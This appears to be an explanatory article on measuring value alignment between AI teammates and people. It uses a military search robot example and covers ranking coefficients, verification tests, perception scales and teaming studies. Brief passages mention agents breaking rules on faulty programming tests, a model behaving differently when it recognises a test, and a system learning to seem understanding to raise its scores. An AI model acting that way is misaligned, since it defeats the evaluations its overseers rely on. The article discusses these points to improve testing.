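The commander, with a weight of 0.7, ranks the courses in the order shown. A robot with a weight of 0.62 swaps the top two and agrees on the other five pairs, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A robot with a weight of 0.55 ranks the first course last, which reverses three of the six pairs, so it scores (3 − 3)/6, or 0.

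The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that it doesn't change under potential-based shaping, a common way of speeding up learning in which the designer adds a bonus for each step towards a goal and subtracts it if the machine moves back. Over a whole trajectory the bonuses and deductions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, so the ranking stays the same as long as all trajectories start from the same situation, or the same mix of situations.

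However, the same score can reflect a minor or a serious disagreement. In the search, the swapped courses differ by only one unit of loss to the commander. In Muslimani and colleagues' own example, a reward function for a car also reverses one pair out of six and scores 0.67, but it ranks a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked.

The score also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. A robot with a weight of 0.95 puts the four courses in the commander's order and scores a perfect 1. But it recommends armour at a 10% site, where the commander would lose 3 units by waiting for it and only 0.7 on average by going in. That advice leaves the commander 2.3 units worse off on average, while advice from the robot with 0.62 never leaves the commander more than 1.3 units worse off at a site. Adding a fifth course that loses 10 units of health and no time reveals the mismatch, because the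 commander ranks it first while the robot with 0.95 still prefers armour everywhere.

A missing attribute can be even harder to spot. Suppose the fifth course is instead the same as armour everywhere, except that the team breaks down a resident's door. The commander ranks it just below armour everywhere. A robot with a weight of exactly 0.7 and no attribute for residents ranks the two equally and agrees with the commander on the other nine pairs. It scores 9/√(10 × 9), or 0.95, even though it ignores the residents. Designers should check which pairs the robot and the commander rank differently, as well as the score.

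### Whether the coefficient helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in a version of the grid world with the hungry and thirsty animal. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart comparing the two rankings was added. Participants also reported a lower workload.

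More than half of the participants had done no better than chance without the help. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no mistakes. A real commander might rank the same two similar missions differently at different times. The study also didn't count the time needed to produce the ranking. Twelve trajectories gave much the same scores as 1,200 in this small world. The researchers took the trajectories from agents they had partly trained on different rewards, so that the behaviour would vary.

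The 2026 follow-up, in which practitioners tuned the moon lander's weights, used comparisons that one of the researchers made by hand. The coefficient reduced the perceived workload by 30%. Because tuning by hand was still slow, Muslimani and colleagues also had a machine learn the reward function directly, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient called Soft-TAC:

score = average of y × tanh(α × (return of first − return of second))

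The return is the total reward of a trajectory, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. As α grows, the score approaches the coefficient.

Soft-TAC's squeezing limits the harm from mistaken comparisons. Under the usual training method, a comparison that strongly contradicts the current reward function keeps influencing the weights, but with Soft-TAC its influence shrinks as the contradiction grows. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by speed. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 on progress along the track, while the usual method learned 0.5. Cars trained on Soft-TAC's reward function averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cars trained on the other function.

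The results were less clear in other tasks. Landers trained on Soft-TAC's function reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, but the difference could be due to chance. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, both methods produced less than half the return that training on the task's real reward did. So a function fitted to people's comparisons can still train a poor agent. A high coefficient on the comparisons used for training is also weak evidence, so the test needs new comparisons.

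### A short test that covers every situation

Rankings of a few missions leave open what the robot will do at sites that none of those missions included. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something closer to a driving test, with a small set of questions that would establish alignment everywhere. They call a machine ε-aligned if, from every starting situation,

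best achievable value − value the machine achieves ≤ ε

with the person's reward function measuring both values. Exact alignment means that ε is zero.

Suppose the drone reports only five threat levels, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The commander, whose weight is 0.7, wants armour at the top three. The designer needs to ask the robot about only two levels, 50% and 30%. If the robot prefers armour at a 50% site, its weight must be above 0.67, and it will also prefer armour at 70% and 90%. If it prefers going in without armour at a 30% site, its weight must be below 0.77, and it will do the same at 10%. Any robot that passes both questions agrees with the commander at every site. The robot with a weight of 0.62 fails the first question, and the one with 0.95 fails the second.

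Brown and colleagues' general method works the same way. Each choice where the person has a clear preference rules out some sets of weights. The method collects these restrictions, drops any that the others imply, and turns the rest into questions. The designer needs to build the test only once and can then give it to any number of machines. In a small grid world where a robot must reach a target without falling in the water, two comparisons between routes were enough.

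The proof requires the machine to be rational, meaning it always acts to maximise some reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of attributes that the person and the machine share. The tester must also be able to learn the machine's weights, its rewards or values in particular situations, or its preferences between trajectories.

Watching what the machine does is not enough to prove that its utility matches the team's. A robot with a weight of exactly two thirds is indifferent at a 50% site, so it might use armour during the test and leave it off the next day. Brown and colleagues tried three rules of thumb for choosing which situations to watch. The most accurate, adapted from a method for teaching machines by example, was nearly perfect in random grid worlds, but it needed more questions than the rule that used the fewest.

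The assumption that the machine and the team share the same attributes is the most likely to fail in practice. If the robot's utility also depends on its battery charge, it could pass both questions when fully charged and refuse armour when the charge is low. The assumption of rationality is also doubtful for language models. In the experiment with faulty programming tests, adding one sentence greatly increased the share of agents that broke a rule, so a model's answers to one wording of a test may not carry over to another. A model that recognises a test might also answer differently from how it acts at work.

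People usually can't state their own weights, so Brown and colleagues had a program learn the weights from comparisons and generate a test from them. In a driving simulation with artificial people, the best tests judged every machine correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot with real people's comparisons, accuracy was 72%, which is too low to certify anything dangerous but could help a designer decide which machine to examine first.

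If the drone can report any percentage, only a weight of exactly 0.7 matches the commander at every possible site, so the designer has to choose a tolerance, ε. If ε is 1.5 units for a single site, the robot with a weight of 0.62 passes and the one with 0.55 fails, because its worst advice loses 2.7 units. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built environments are enough to establish ε-alignment across endless variations of a task. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the machine would do in it, so the test can't be used on most real robots.

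### Asking the people who work with it

Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure how the soldier sees the robot, which none of the tests above measures. They collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies and reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts. They then had 607 people use these items to rate AI systems in six scenarios, and cut the list to 15 by statistical analysis. They dropped two more items using data from a second sample of 259 people.

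The remaining 13 items form two groups. Eight measure value understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". Five measure value manifestation, or whether the system's actions and results reflect what the user wanted, with items such as "led me away from what I wanted". Users rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, and the researcher reverses the scores on negative items and averages each group. The overall score is the mean of the two averages, so the groups count equally even though one has more items.

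To check that the scale detects misalignment, Hegemann and colleagues showed people better and worse versions of two scenarios. A self-driving car turned left either carefully or riskily, and a travel agent planned a cheap trip to London but in one version chose London, Ontario and ignored the budget. The better versions scored much higher on manifestation, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. On understanding, they scored higher by 0.24 for the car and 0.45 for the travel agent.

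The travel agent is a slightly odd test of values, because choosing the wrong London is mainly a mistake about facts. The scale's manifestation score also rose and fell with how reliable and competent people thought a system was. The designer therefore can't tell from a low score whether the robot has the wrong weights or is just bad at its job. The participants watched or read about these systems but never worked with them. There are no typical scores to compare against yet, so a 3.8 means little by itself, but a designer can use the scale to compare two versions of the same robot.

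*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the machine that helps them score highest. Its 241 participants played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and may give each other only a few kinds of hint. Each person played four games with one AI partner and four with another, and rated the teamwork after each set. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it.

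With a bot that moved at random excluded, the correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was only 0.20. The variety of the AI's moves predicted the ratings better (0.30), as did a measure of how closely the players' successive moves were related (0.33), although the latter figure comes from fitting a curve instead of a straight line. An AI's average score with separately trained versions of itself (0.23) also predicted the ratings slightly better than its score with the human. Its average score with unrelated AIs had almost no predictive value.

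These correlations are all weak and come from only seven agents. Variety may also be an advantage only in Hanabi, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, since people on a production line would probably prefer a predictable partner. The evidence on obvious mistakes seems more likely to apply outside Hanabi. Players could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the information the AI already had was enough to show that the card couldn't be played. If a robot's choice is sound but looks strange, the robot may need to explain it in advance.

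The team's score is also a poor measure of cooperation. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) paired AI agents with people in Overcooked, a game about preparing soup. They counted how often one player's action made the other's next useful action possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter for the other to collect. Teams could score highly with very little of this cooperation, because one player can do most of the cooking while the other stands idle. Likewise, a team with a poor robot can get a good result if the soldier ignores all of the robot's bad advice.

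Some tasks go faster if people work separately, so low cooperation isn't always a fault. The designer should therefore record who did what and how often the soldier had to overrule the robot.

### When the tests disagree

If the robot's rankings match the commander's but its actions don't, changing the utility function's weights won't help, because the fault lies in a later step, as it did with the StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield.

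The opposite result is easier to miss because nothing has gone wrong yet. The robot with a weight of 0.55 gives perfect advice as long as the drone works. A designer might reasonably deploy it for one mission with a reliable drone, but its good advice there doesn't justify reusing it in a new town.

Results from the perception test can also differ from those of the other two, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose the soldier's own weight is 0.4 and the robot correctly follows the commander's 0.7. The soldier will keep hearing advice to wait for armour, consider it a waste of time, and may give the robot a low score for manifestation. The soldier is right that the robot doesn't share their priorities. But the low score reflects a disagreement between the soldier and the commander, and making the robot sound more sympathetic would only hide it.

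A high score can mislead too. In Bhat and colleagues' main experiment, people put much more trust in the robot that adopted their weights, but the team's performance did not clearly improve, so designers can't infer one from the other. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, argue that researchers need to evaluate both whether aligned systems are better and whether users trust them more.

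### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that don't require a running machine, since mistakes are easy to fix at that stage. Metzger (2026) makes a similar case for software teams in *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, arguing that researchers can assess an agent's alignment from its specification, prompts and constraints, but can measure collaboration only by watching the team work. The paper is a research plan, so nobody has yet shown that good early scores predict good teamwork in software teams.

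For the town search, the designer would first ask the commander, the soldier and some residents to separately rank the same set of possible missions. The set should include pairs that differ only in something the function leaves out, such as a broken door. The designer would then compute a coefficient for each person. Averaging the coefficients would hide the disagreement between the commander and the residents, which somebody has to settle before training a robot.

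Once the robot can answer questions, the designer can ask what it prefers at threat levels just above and just below those where the commander would change their mind. Next, the designer can simulate a mission, with the drone working in some runs and broken in others. The designer should weight each wrong recommendation by how much it matters to the commander and then add up the results, because ten harmless disagreements matter less than one serious one.

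Soldiers should join only after that, in a trial with at least two versions of the robot. The designer records the result, the soldiers' effort and how often they overrule the robot's advice. Each soldier also fills in the perception scale for each version. If the soldiers prefer a version that did worse in simulation, the designer should find out why before choosing a version.

Testing has to continue after deployment. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process, and a new commander, a software update or a different kind of town can make an earlier result unreliable. Repeating the two preference questions takes a minute, so the team can do it before every mission. Soldiers could also occasionally fill in a six-item version of the perception scale, although Hegemann and colleagues have so far checked it only on the data they used to create it.

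If those scores drop or people repeatedly overrule the robot's advice, that is a reason to repeat the ranking and behaviour tests, but not to train the robot to raise its scores. Hegemann and colleagues suggest studying their scale as a training signal, but warn that a system might learn to seem understanding without becoming so. They therefore suggest pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. The designer would also need to keep some of those measures out of training so that they still work as a test.
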